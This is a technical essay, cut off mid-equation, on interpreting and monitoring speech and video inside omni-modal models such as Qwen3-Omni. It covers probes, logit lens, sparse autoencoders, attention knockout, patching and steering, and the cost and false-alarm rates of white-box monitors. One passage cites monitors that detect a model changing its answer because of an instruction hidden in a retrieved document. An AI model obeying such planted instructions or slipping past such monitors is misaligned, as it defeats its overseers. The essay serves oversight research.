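# Interpreting Speech and Video Inside Omni-Modal Models: What Can and Cannot Yet Be Monitored

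## How a model takes in sound and video, and how its internal states are read

An omni-modal model is a language model that accepts text, images, sound and video together and answers in text, and sometimes in speech. Older systems chained several programs together. One transcribed the speech, another worked out who was talking, and a language model worked from the resulting text. An omni-modal model instead turns sound and pictures into the same kind of vectors it uses for words, and a single network processes them all. Tone of voice, which a transcript drops, can therefore reach the part of the system that composes the answer. But without an intermediate transcript, there is no readable record of what the model took from the recording. Interpretability researchers try to recover that information from the numbers inside the network.

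The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes one such model, built by the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team released the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, under a licence that lets anyone download and alter them. Researchers need the weights to copy out or change a model's internal states. The team offers the newer Qwen3.5-Omni (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026) through an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns answers. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) presents a September 2026 successor with the same overall design. Outside research tends to lag behind the releases. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) both mainly study a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni, the generation before Qwen3-Omni.

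### A recorded call

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a ten-minute recording of a video call and asks whether the customer approved a payment. At minute seven, someone off camera sarcastically says "yes, go ahead", a remark that lasts two seconds. Because the agent can operate software as well as reply, it may make the payment if it concludes that the customer agreed.

The job is ordinary for current models. According to *Qwen3.8-Omni*, the 2026 model takes in up to an hour of meeting video, separates the speakers, lists the action items and, with tools attached, sends emails and organises tasks. Qwen's page for the open Qwen3-Omni weights already lists function calls from audio input, so a spoken request can trigger an action in other software.

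The operator could learn little from the agent's answer alone. A "no" looks right, but the model might have given it because it never registered the remark, in which case it would also miss a sincere approval at the same volume. A "yes" could mean that the model missed the sarcasm or attributed the voice to the customer. Or its internal states might have represented both the tone and the speaker correctly without the answer depending on either. These faults need different fixes, so a useful monitor would report whether the two seconds of speech affected the model's internal states, whether those states represent the speaker and the tone, and whether that information changed the answer.

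### From recording to token sequence

A microphone produces a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. Qwen3-Omni's software resamples it to 16,000 readings per second, so the two-second remark at minute seven becomes 32,000 numbers. The software then slides a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps, and at each step measures the energy in each of 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The result is a mel-spectrogram, effectively a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The remark takes up about 200 columns, one per step.

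The audio encoder is the network that turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors. In Qwen3-Omni, it is a transformer with about 0.6 billion parameters. Convolutional layers, which apply small learned filters, first shrink the time axis by a factor of eight. Attention layers then let each slice of sound draw on others within a window of one to eight seconds. The encoder outputs one vector per 80 milliseconds, or about twenty-five for the remark. Because attention mixes in neighbouring speech, each vector reflects more than its own 80 milliseconds.

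The encoder's training is relevant to whether it preserves the sarcasm. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the encoder was trained on 20 million hours of audio: 80 percent Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts, 10 percent speech recognition in other languages, and 10 percent broader audio understanding. Nine tenths of the data therefore trained the encoder to recognise words. It may still preserve tone, since the way a sentence is spoken helps with recognising it, but the training mix is a good reason to test for tone rather than assume it.

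Video goes through similar steps. The software samples frames at a variable rate, pairs consecutive frames, and cuts them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A vision encoder of about 540 million parameters, which Qwen3-Omni shares with the picture-and-video model Qwen3-VL, converts the patches into vectors. A learned adapter then maps these vectors into the language model's input space. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the adapter as a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two square of neighbouring vectors into one. Each visual token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels across two frames.

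Visual information also enters the language model by a second route. The system takes features from three intermediate layers of the vision encoder and adds them directly to the internal states of the language model's first three layers. The Qwen team calls this DeepStack, and Qwen3-Omni inherits it. It can spoil an experiment that assumes all visual information enters at the input.

After the adapters, all inputs have the same format. Selvakumar and colleagues write the visual and audio inputs as vectors $e^V_i$ and $e^A_i$ in $\mathbb{R}^{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the language model (2,048 in Qwen3-Omni). Each vector takes up one token, or position in the sequence. Anyone can look up a text token in a fixed vocabulary of some 150,000 entries, but no such list exists for audio tokens, which are whatever vectors the adapter outputs.

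The tokens then need an order. Suharitdamrong and colleagues describe a video with its soundtrack as a run of short time windows, with the picture and sound of each window side by side:

$$\mathcal{I} = [\,s_1,\dots,s_{N_S};\; V_1, A_1,\, V_2, A_2,\,\dots,\,V_C, A_C;\; q_1,\dots,q_{N_Q}\,]$$

Here the $s$ tokens are the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), $V_c$ and $A_c$ are the visual and audio tokens of window $c$, and the $q$ tokens are the user's question. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) introduced this time-based interleaving, with two-second windows. Qwen3-Omni drops the fixed windows and gives every token a time index tied to clock time, plus height and width indices for patches of a frame. The off-camera voice and the faces on screen at that moment therefore have matching time indices. Starting with Qwen3.5-Omni, the team also writes timestamps into the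 sequence as ordinary text.

### From token sequence to answer

The language model proper, which the Qwen team calls the Thinker, is a transformer with 48 layers. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, because each layer routes a token through a few of its many small sub-networks. At every layer $l$, each token $i$ has a hidden state $h_i^l$, also called an activation: a vector of 2,048 numbers. A layer updates it by addition,

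$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^l$ is what attention brings in from other positions and $f_i^l$ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on this position alone. The attention part is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V.$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned projections of the hidden states. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how strongly each position draws on every other position, and $V$ holds the content passed between positions. (This $V$ is unrelated to the visual tokens.) The mask $M$ is zero where position $i$ may draw on position $j$, and minus infinity where it may not. Information moves between tokens only through attention. In language models, the mask blocks each position from drawing on later ones, so information moves only forwards.

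At the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. For spoken replies, a second, smaller network called the Talker produces speech from the Thinker's text and its audio and visual features. The Qwen team kept the text separate partly so that a safety filter can edit it before anything is spoken.

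Because of the forward-only rule, the hidden states at minute seven of the call cannot depend on the question about the payment, which comes after the recording. They would be the same if the user had asked about the weather. Whatever a researcher finds in those states is available to the model, but the researcher can tell whether the model used it for this question only from the later positions.

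### Methods that leave the computation alone

The simplest way to read a hidden state is a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to detect some property. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top} h_i^l + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. To build one for sarcasm, a researcher would collect sarcastic and sincere remarks, run them through the model, store the hidden states from one layer and fit $w$ and $b$ to the labels. Researchers usually score the result by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In work on text models, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, took standard probes from a point four fifths of the way through the network and trained them to predict whether a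 separate safety model would call a reply unsafe. They reached 0.965 on one set of prompts and 0.886 on another.

A high score shows that the hidden states contain the property or something correlated with it in the data. This ambiguity is a serious problem for sound. If the sarcastic clips in the training set happen to be louder, a loudness detector will score very well. The score also doesn't show whether any later layer uses the direction $w$, because $w$ comes from the researcher rather than the model.

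The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and passes it through the output layer as if the network ended there:

$$p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^l).$$

The result is a ranking of words by how well they match the state. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three audio-language models, which accept sound and text but not video. The researchers ended the prompt with a phrase such as "The speaker's emotion is" and checked at every layer whether the correct label outranked the alternatives. Selvakumar and colleagues applied the lens to the audio tokens themselves. At the positions of a typing sound, the top-ranked words included "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese, though such words emerged mainly in the last five layers. In some cases, the correct sound appeared among the top-ranked words but not in the model's written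 description.

The lens can detect only information that the output layer maps to a word. It might well return "yes" at the remark's twenty-five positions, but no single word obviously corresponds to a sarcastic intonation. If the lens returned no such word, that would be weak evidence that the model had lost the intonation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do without both labels and vocabulary. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form it computes

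$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d,$$

and training minimises $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term demands a faithful reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many entries at once. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature, ideally one that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researcher finds out what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most. That last step is interpretation and can go wrong: a feature that fires on sarcastic clips may be tracking slow speech, or one actor's voice. Like the probe and the lens, an autoencoder shows what is present.

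Attention scores can be a misleading guide to which tokens a model uses, because a model can attend strongly to tokens that don't affect its answer. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found this in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, where the last token's attention to video rises sharply at layer 31 and stays high to the end. When they blocked that attention from layer 31 onwards, accuracy on a benchmark about speakers in videos stayed at 42.24 percent. When they also blocked sound and extended the block to all text tokens, accuracy rose slightly, to 42.52 percent. The high scores were concentrated on a few visual tokens that had abnormally large values but carried no information the answer needed.

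### Methods that intervene

That blocking experiment is a case of attention knockout. The researcher picks a set of source tokens $S$, a set of target tokens $T$ and some layers, and sets the mask $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every $i$ in $T$ and $j$ in $S$. The targets can then no longer draw on the sources at those layers, while everything else runs as before. The measure of the effect is the relative change in the probability of the model's answer,

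$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}.$$

Suharitdamrong and colleagues slide a window of seven layers through the network and plot $\Delta p$ at each depth, using only questions the model answers correctly. For the call, one would cut off the question and answer tokens from the audio of minute seven. A large drop means that the answer depended on this connection.

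A value near zero is harder to interpret. It shows that the model can manage without the route, but the information may still have had an influence, because later tokens may have already picked up the remark and passed it on. Newer designs complicate knockouts further. The backbone in *Qwen3.8-Omni* alternates attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of everything so far in a state of fixed size. Changing the attention mask does nothing to that summary, so a knockout on such a model would have to deal with it separately.

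Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another. Take two versions of the call, identical except that in one the remark is sincere. Run both. Then run the sarcastic version again, but at layer $l$ and at the positions of the remark, overwrite the hidden states with those from the sincere run:

$$h_i^l(x_{\text{sarcastic}}) \leftarrow h_i^l(x_{\text{sincere}}).$$

If the answer flips from "no" to "yes", the difference between the two recordings at that place in the network is enough to change the outcome. The recordings must line up token by token and differ only in tone. Otherwise, another difference, such as a cough, could have caused the flip.

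*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) shows that when visual features enter a model at several layers, patching only the first can leave some of the original features in play. The experiment scrambled the order of the video features in Qwen3-VL, then patched in states from a run with the correct order. Patching at the entrance to the first layer left accuracy about 1.5 percentage points below normal, because DeepStack kept adding scrambled features inside the first three layers after each patch. Patching all three layers brought the gap below one point. Qwen3-Omni also uses DeepStack, so patching experiments on it need to account for the same effect.

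In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the hidden states,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

with $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength, and watches the output. The direction may come from a probe, from an autoencoder feature or from the average difference between two groups of examples. If adding a "sarcasm" direction turns the agent's "yes" into "no", then the answer is sensitive to that direction. It does not follow that the direction played any part in the ordinary run. A strong push can also move the hidden states somewhere that no actual recording would ever put them. Of these interventions, knockout and patching come closest to the operator's question about the payment, because they test whether material from this particular recording made a difference.

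### White-box monitoring

A white-box monitor reads a model's hidden states while the model runs and uses them to predict something about its behaviour. The usual alternative is a black-box monitor, which has access only to inputs and outputs. It is often a second language model that reads the conversation and any written reasoning from the agent. In the case of the call, a black-box monitor with a transcript would flag nothing, because the transcript contains the words "yes, go ahead" at minute seven and the agent reports an approval. Giving the monitor the recording would help, but the result would be a second model's judgment of the call, which would not show what happened inside the first model.

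Most white-box monitors are probes, and Bakker and Louizos note that developers already use them against misuse in models that serve the public. Their main attraction so far is how little computation they need. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with a tiny fraction of the computation, since the monitored model produces the hidden states anyway. It recommends probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a slower monitor.

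Probes need upkeep because their weights refer to the coordinates of one model, and the next release has different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos worked around this problem for text by describing each example using its angles to a fixed set of reference examples. Probes transferred this way kept at least 85 percent of their above-chance performance on average, but some transfers failed even when the new model clearly contained the information.

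It is not clear whether hidden states reveal anything that the visible text does not, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* leaves the question open. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested part of it directly. They first steered a text model along a random direction and found that their monitors could report the sign of the push, which appeared nowhere in the text. This showed that the monitors could read purely internal information.

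The main experiment tested whether monitors could detect that a model had changed its answer because of a hint from the user or an instruction hidden in a document it had retrieved. Some monitors used the internal states from the original run. Others used a replay through the same model with something altered, such as the wording, the chat format or the system prompt. Across four models, monitors using the original states scored between 0.96 and 0.98 AUROC, and those using a paraphrased replay scored between 0.87 and 0.91. Replays that kept the exact words did much better than paraphrases, and the strongest of these scored at most 0.014 below the original states. The advantage of the original states was larger for inputs where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour.

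For text, feeding the same words through the model again recovers nearly everything a monitor can use. For speech, one could replay either the recording or a transcript. The recording preserves the sarcasm, so a similar result would not be surprising. A transcript removes the sarcasm before the monitor starts, and the 0.014 that Oldfield and colleagues measured on written conversations is not an estimate of that loss.

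## What the interpretability gap consists of and how large it is

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. For models that take in sound and video, it helps to split this gap into four parts. Coverage is about which models and kinds of recording researchers have studied. Method is about which tools they have tried. Causal evidence is about whether the findings rest on interventions, such as patching and knockout, or only on patterns in the hidden states. Use is about whether anyone runs the result as a monitor. Progress on one part does not guarantee progress on another. For example, researchers could try every known tool on a single small model, and an operator could run a probe that nobody has tested by intervention.

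### What a monitor has to establish

How much each part matters depends on what the operator needs to know. For the recorded call, a monitor has to establish four things:

1. The remark reached the language model. The hidden states should differ from those that the same call would produce with two seconds of silence at minute seven. If they don't, the encoder or the adapter lost the remark.
2. The model read the remark correctly, as sarcasm from someone other than the customer. Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders all address this question.
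3. The remark influenced the answer. Only an intervention can settle this.
4. The monitor noticed in time, which here means before the agent sends the payment.

It is hard to show in real time that what a monitor detects influences the model's answers. A probe takes little enough compute to run alongside the model, but it cannot show influence. A patching experiment can, but it needs further runs of the recording and, in the cleanest design, a sincere version of the call, which the operator of a live system does not have. A practical monitor would therefore probably use interventions before deployment to show that the model's answers depend on what the probe detects, then rely on the probe while the model is in service.

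### When each method reached sound and video

Researchers developed the logit lens, sparse features and interventions on hidden states using text-only models, as *Represented but Ignored* (2026) notes. That study applies all three to tone of voice in audio-language models. The logit lens dates from 2020 and reached audio-language models in June 2025 with *AudioLens*, which Yang and colleagues presented as the first study of how such models process sound internally.

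Later papers also claimed to be first. In February 2026, Faisal, Ta and colleagues announced in *AR&D* the first mechanistic interpretability framework for audio-language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used the resulting features to steer it. This claim is compatible with the earlier one if "mechanistic" is used as Barez and colleagues define it, for work that examines a model's internals and supports its claims by intervening. A logit-lens reading alone is not an intervention. The boundary is blurry, though, because Yang and colleagues also intervened by feeding attribute-rich states from earlier layers into deeper ones, and accuracy rose by 16.3 percent in relative terms.

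Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, could still write in March 2026 that interpretability work on speech and audio relied heavily on observation. They ran five models on a recording, then on silence, and then on silence again with selected hidden states copied in from the first run. Their measure is the recovery rate,

$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

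where each $P$ is the probability of the correct answer and "corrupted" refers to the silent run. A rate near 1 means that the copied states are enough to restore the answer. Chen and colleagues copied states only at the positions of the text prompt, so the rate shows where the prompt had picked up information from the sound. In all five models, the last position before the answer recovered the most. The depth varied by family. In the two Qwen models, patching had almost no effect in the early layers and then a sharp one at around layers 18 to 31, while in the two DeSTA models the effect grew gradually and levelled off after layer 15. A developer who moved a monitor from one family to the other would have to find the right layer again.

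In June 2026, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, added circuit discovery, the search for a subset of components that can carry out a task more or less by itself. The dates line up as follows:

| Method | Text models | Models that take sound | What the study claims to be first at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 2020 | June 2025, Yang and colleagues | Internal processing in audio-language models |
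| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | February 2026, Faisal and colleagues | Mechanistic framework for audio-language models |
| Causal tracing (a form of patching) | 2022 | March 2026, Chen and colleagues | No such claim |
| Attention knockout | 2023 | April 2026, Selvakumar and colleagues | Mechanistic study of audio-visual models |
| Circuit discovery | 2022 | June 2026, Cho and colleagues | Mechanistic analysis of conflicts between text and sound |

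The delay was shorter than it looks from these dates. Qwen-Audio, one of the models that Yang and colleagues examined, only appeared in November 2023, so nobody could have applied the logit lens to it in 2020. The first observations came about a year and a half after its release, and the interventions came somewhat over two years after it.

Research on still-image models followed the same sequence earlier, with the logit lens in use by 2024, and silent video came next. *CircuitProbe* (July 2025) used attention knockout to find which visual tokens the first word of an answer depends on. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (August 2025) separately blocked attention from the frames to the question, between frames, and within a frame. *Map the Flow* (2025) and *From Vision to Language* (2026) used the same technique on other video models. Work on video with its soundtrack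 began in April 2026 and continues. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (November 2026) traces the scores of generated words across modalities.

Researchers have now tried each standard tool on a model that takes sound, so in that sense the method gap has nearly closed. But only a few studies have used each tool. In June 2026, Cho and colleagues could name four recent studies of the internals of audio-language models: two with sparse autoencoders, one with causal tracing and one with steering.

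### Counting what exists

Surveys of interpretability research give a rough idea of how much of it covers sound and video. The one by Barez and colleagues covers methods up to mid-2026 in fifteen chapters, and no heading in its table of contents mentions images, sound or video. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) groups its material into three model families: models that match images with text, such as CLIP, image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and chat models that read images, such as LLaVA. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) list 27 earlier surveys of explainable AI and describe none as covering sound, though they had little reason to look for such surveys in a paper on visual recognition.

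Released sparse autoencoders are a more useful measure, because they determine what a researcher without a large computing budget can do. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's collection, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team trained it on hidden states from text alone. Alibaba's collection, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), has 14 groups of autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its report lists no Omni model and describes the training data only as in-house pretraining data.

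One of those seven, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has the same number of layers and the same hidden-state width as the Thinker in Qwen3-Omni, so a researcher could pass the Thinker's hidden states through the existing dictionary unmodified. The dictionary was built for the text model and may not describe audio tokens well, but testing it would take little compute. By comparison, Faisal and colleagues covered three layers of one model, using about 118,000 audio clips. Even for text, dictionary releases lag behind model releases. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project, had to train its own autoencoder for Gemma 4 because Google had not yet released one.

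These studies mostly used small models. Selvakumar and colleagues did most of their work on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, and Cho and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The open Qwen3-Omni has 30 billion but uses only a fraction of them for any one token, so the tenfold difference from the smallest model is partly nominal. Selvakumar and colleagues also checked their findings on Qwen3-Omni. Access is a harder limit than size, because outsiders cannot study the hidden states of models that developers offer only through an API that returns answers.

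The largest gap in coverage is in the kinds of recordings studied, which don't include anything like a sarcastic aside in a ten-minute meeting. Yang and colleagues used the SAKURA benchmark to study four attributes: the speaker's gender, emotion and language, and the animal making a sound. Chen and colleagues used the same benchmark and attributes. Cho and colleagues used synthetic speech in which one word or phrase changes the meaning of a sentence. Selvakumar and colleagues used 500 videos, half of which had their soundtrack replaced with one from elsewhere.

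The gap is widest in practical use. Developers, including Google for Gemini, already run probes to detect misuse in text, but studies of sound have mostly used their findings to repair models. Cho and colleagues routed late-layer audio states back into earlier layers, which raised the share of conflicts that the model resolved in favour of the sound from 0.35 to 0.46. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) steers models using attention heads that specialise in audio. Chen and colleagues come closest to proposing a monitor. They noticed that models seem to retrieve information from the sound at the positions where the prompt lists the possible answers, and they suggest checking whether this step fails to detect when the model is guessing. They did not build or test such a detector.

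### The older study of speech encoders

Researchers studied the internals of stand-alone speech encoders long before audio-language models existed, and Chen and colleagues call the internal dynamics of these encoders well documented. Yang and colleagues describe layer-by-layer and neuron-by-neuron studies of where an encoder represents acoustic detail, linguistic content and the speaker. Most of these studies covered self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled recordings, and others covered speech recognisers and emotion classifiers.

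This work includes many probes but few interventions. In *Behind the Scenes*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of speech research in general. They froze the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and trained a small classifier on top to choose between four emotions. Average recall was 0.582 for the version called large-v2 but only 0.433 for its successor, large-v3, where guessing would give 0.25. When they also trained small additional matrices inside the encoder, the two versions reached 0.774 and 0.767. How easily a simple classifier can read emotion from an encoder can therefore differ considerably between two releases of the same product. Circuit discovery first reached this field in September 2026, with *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026). An encoder does not output words, so the method needs an extra task-specific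 layer on top, and researchers must then check that the circuit they find is not a product of that layer.

Encoder studies can help the payment agent's operator judge only whether the tone of the remark could have reached the language model. They cannot show what happened after the adapter, where information can also be lost. When the models in *AudioLens* named an attribute wrongly, the logit lens often favoured the correct label at some middle layer of the language model but no longer did so in deeper layers. The three models were weak at identifying emotion, choosing correctly from five options in 34, 43 and 64 percent of clips, compared with around 90 percent for the language spoken.

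### The argument that the tools do not carry over

In the position paper *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (June 2025), Agarwal argues that neglect is only part of the problem, because methods designed for one type of input misrepresent models that combine several. The main example is a diagnostic model that reads a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One method highlights a region of the lung, another highlights a phrase in the notes, and both look sensible. Yet the model may have ignored the X-ray altogether, and neither highlight would reveal it. Agarwal makes the same point about sarcasm, where tone reverses the meaning of positive words.

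The paper then gives several reasons to expect mechanistic tools to fail. Different encoders share no units, such as neurons or attention heads, that a researcher could compare. The layers that fuse the inputs entangle them, so changing one has unpredictable effects on the rest. Inputs influence each other through distributed pathways, with "no analog to 'circuits'". Sparse autoencoders need either one dictionary per input type, which misses interactions, or a joint dictionary, which quickly becomes intractable. The logit lens needs tokens that correspond to words.

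Later studies have tested most of these premises on sound, and the results count against them as general claims. The lack of common units is a real problem across encoders, but in an omni-modal model a single transformer processes every token after the adapters. This also resolves much of the dilemma about dictionaries. Faisal and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the language model's own hidden states and found features that people could name. They did not look for features that combine sound with another input, so that part of the objection stands. On entanglement, Chen and colleagues restored answers by patching, which would be unlikely to work if interventions had unpredictable effects.

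The evidence on circuits is less clear-cut. Cho and colleagues recovered at least 80 percent of normal performance with 20 percent of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10 percent in a second model, Ultravox. So circuits exist, but a fifth of a network is large for a circuit, and the audio circuits generally worked less well than text circuits of the same size. Agarwal's term "distributed" is a fair description of this result.

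The evidence against the logit lens was the weakest from the start. It came from a model that reads graphs (networks of linked documents), where the words favoured at graph tokens stayed the same from layer to layer. Agarwal attributes this to how such models learn, an explanation that does not apply in the same form to models trained to produce text about sound. Selvakumar and colleagues applied the lens to audio tokens and had a language model judge whether the decoded words captured the sounds in the clip. The score was 61.4 percent.

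The X-ray argument survives all this, and so does the remedy that follows from it: remove one input and see what changes. Agarwal defines a model's reliance on input $m$ as

$$\Delta f_m = |f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{-m})|,$$

the change in output when a neutral stand-in replaces that input. The silent run in Chen and colleagues' experiment is a test of this kind. Agarwal also requires the explanation to change along with the output, by an amount $\Delta E_m$ that satisfies

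$$\Delta E_m \ge \alpha_m \Delta f_m - \beta_m,$$

with $\alpha_m$ positive and $\beta_m$ zero or more. The paper presents this condition as protection against both understating and overstating an input's role, but the inequality sets only a lower limit. If the model ignored the sound, $\Delta f_m$ is zero, and the condition holds however much credit the explanation gives to the sound. It would need an upper limit as well to catch an explanation that credits the speaker's tone when the model had answered from the words alone.

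## The length of audio and video token streams

A monitor may need to find a two-second sarcastic remark in a ten-minute call. Recordings produce so many tokens that white-box monitoring could be impractical. The hidden states could take up too much storage, averaging over them could hide a short event, searching for the highest score could set off constant false alarms, and probes trained on short inputs could fail on long ones. These concerns are partly correct, but most also apply to long texts. Researchers have tested the last one on texts far longer than the call.

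### How many tokens a recording produces

Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, counted the text tokens in the transcripts of LibriSpeech, about 960 hours of English audiobook readings. They found an average of 3.32 tokens per second of speech, so a transcript of the call would have about 2,000 tokens, or fewer if the speakers pause a lot.

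Audio takes up more positions, though the number has been falling. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2-Audio produces 25 tokens per second, which makes 15,000 for the call. Qwen3-Omni produces one vector per 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 per second, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a rate of 6.25. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that compresses a video's soundtrack from 25 tokens per second to one. DeSTA2 produces 64 tokens however long the clip is, so each token covers more sound in a longer clip.

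Video adds many more tokens. Google's developer page *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens per video frame by default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, or 280 at the high setting, plus 25 per second of sound. Google's guide to video input gives slightly different counts (66 or 258 per frame, and 32 per second of sound) and a default of one frame per second.

| Input | Tokens per second | Ten-minute call | Two-second remark |
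|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 3.32 | 2,000 | 7 |
| Sound, Qwen2-Audio or Gemini | 25 | 15,000 | 50 |
| Sound, Qwen3-Omni | 12.5 | 7,500 | 25 |
| Sound, Qwen3.5-Omni | 6.25 | 3,750 | 12 or 13 |
| Soundtrack, HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | 1 | 600 | 2 |
| Video, Gemini default | 70 | 42,000 | 140 |
| Video, Gemini high | 280 | 168,000 | 560 |

In the newest models, sound takes only about twice as many tokens as its transcript, and video frames make up most of the stream. Qwen3.5-Omni can process 256,000 tokens at once, which is enough for ten hours of sound but only a little over 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second. The ten-minute call would probably not fit at that resolution unless the software shrank or skipped some frames.

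### Storing the hidden states

The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 3,584 numbers. At 25 audio tokens per second and two bytes per number, one layer's hidden states for the call take up

$$15{,}000 \times 3{,}584 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 108 \text{ MB},$$

and all 28 layers take up about 3 GB. The transcript would need 14 MB per layer. A researcher who wanted to train a probe on 10,000 such calls would have to store about 1.1 terabytes for a single layer, which fits on one ordinary disk. Saving every layer would take 30 terabytes, a good reason to choose the layer on a small sample first.

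A deployed monitor doesn't need to store the hidden states, because a linear probe can add each token's score to a running total and then discard that token's hidden state. Each score takes 3,584 multiplications. The model performs roughly 7 billion for the same token, about one per parameter, so the probe adds around one part in two million to the computation. This ratio stays the same for longer recordings because the probe's computation and the model's grow together.

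### Averages and short events

A probe scores every token, and the monitor has to combine the scores into one verdict on the call. If it takes the average, the remark accounts for 50 of the 15,000 audio tokens, or one in 300. In the transcript it accounts for about 7 tokens in 2,000, which is also one in 300. Slicing the sound more finely multiplies the tokens in the remark and in the rest of the call by the same factor. Averaging therefore does bury short events, but no more in sound than in text. (The shares differ a little in practice, because silence produces audio tokens and no text.)

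Dilution gets worse when the monitor averages over video tokens too. The remark's 50 audio tokens together make up 1/1,140 of the total at Gemini's default setting and 1/3,660 at the high setting. The speaker is off camera, so the video tokens are unlikely to carry much information about the tone. This is easy to fix, because the software can identify the audio positions and average over those alone. A probe restricted to audio positions can still pick up some visual information, because attention lets those positions draw on earlier frames.

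### Maxima and false alarms

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution, since no number of low scores can pull down a peak. But every additional token is another chance for a false peak. If each token has a probability $p$ of crossing the threshold by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

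With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, this gives 18 percent for the transcript's 2,000 tokens and 78 percent for 15,000 audio tokens. It gives 53 percent at Qwen3-Omni's lower token rate and 31 percent at Qwen3.5-Omni's.

The assumption of independence makes the audio figures too high. Neighbouring audio tokens share much of their content, so a cough that causes a mistake by the probe at one position will probably cause mistakes at the next few. If mistakes come in runs of 25 tokens, or one second of sound, the call still contains 1.5 mistakes on average but only 0.06 runs, and the chance of a false alarm drops to about 6 percent. Mistakes in text also cluster, though probably less.

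The length of the runs depends on the probe and the recordings, but a developer can set a threshold without knowing that length, by running the probe on complete, ordinary calls and picking the score that, say, one call in a thousand exceeds. With more tokens per call, the threshold may have to be higher, and the monitor will then miss some of the fainter cases of sarcasm.

### The Gemini probe study

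In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both effects on very long texts. They wanted probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, using hidden states from the layer halfway through the model. Nearly all the examples were short (under 10,000 tokens for attacks). The tests included requests embedded in large amounts of program code, in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers set each probe's threshold on short prompts only, so the long prompts tested whether the probes generalised to greater lengths.

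The simplest design, the mean probe, averages the linear scores of all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j,$$

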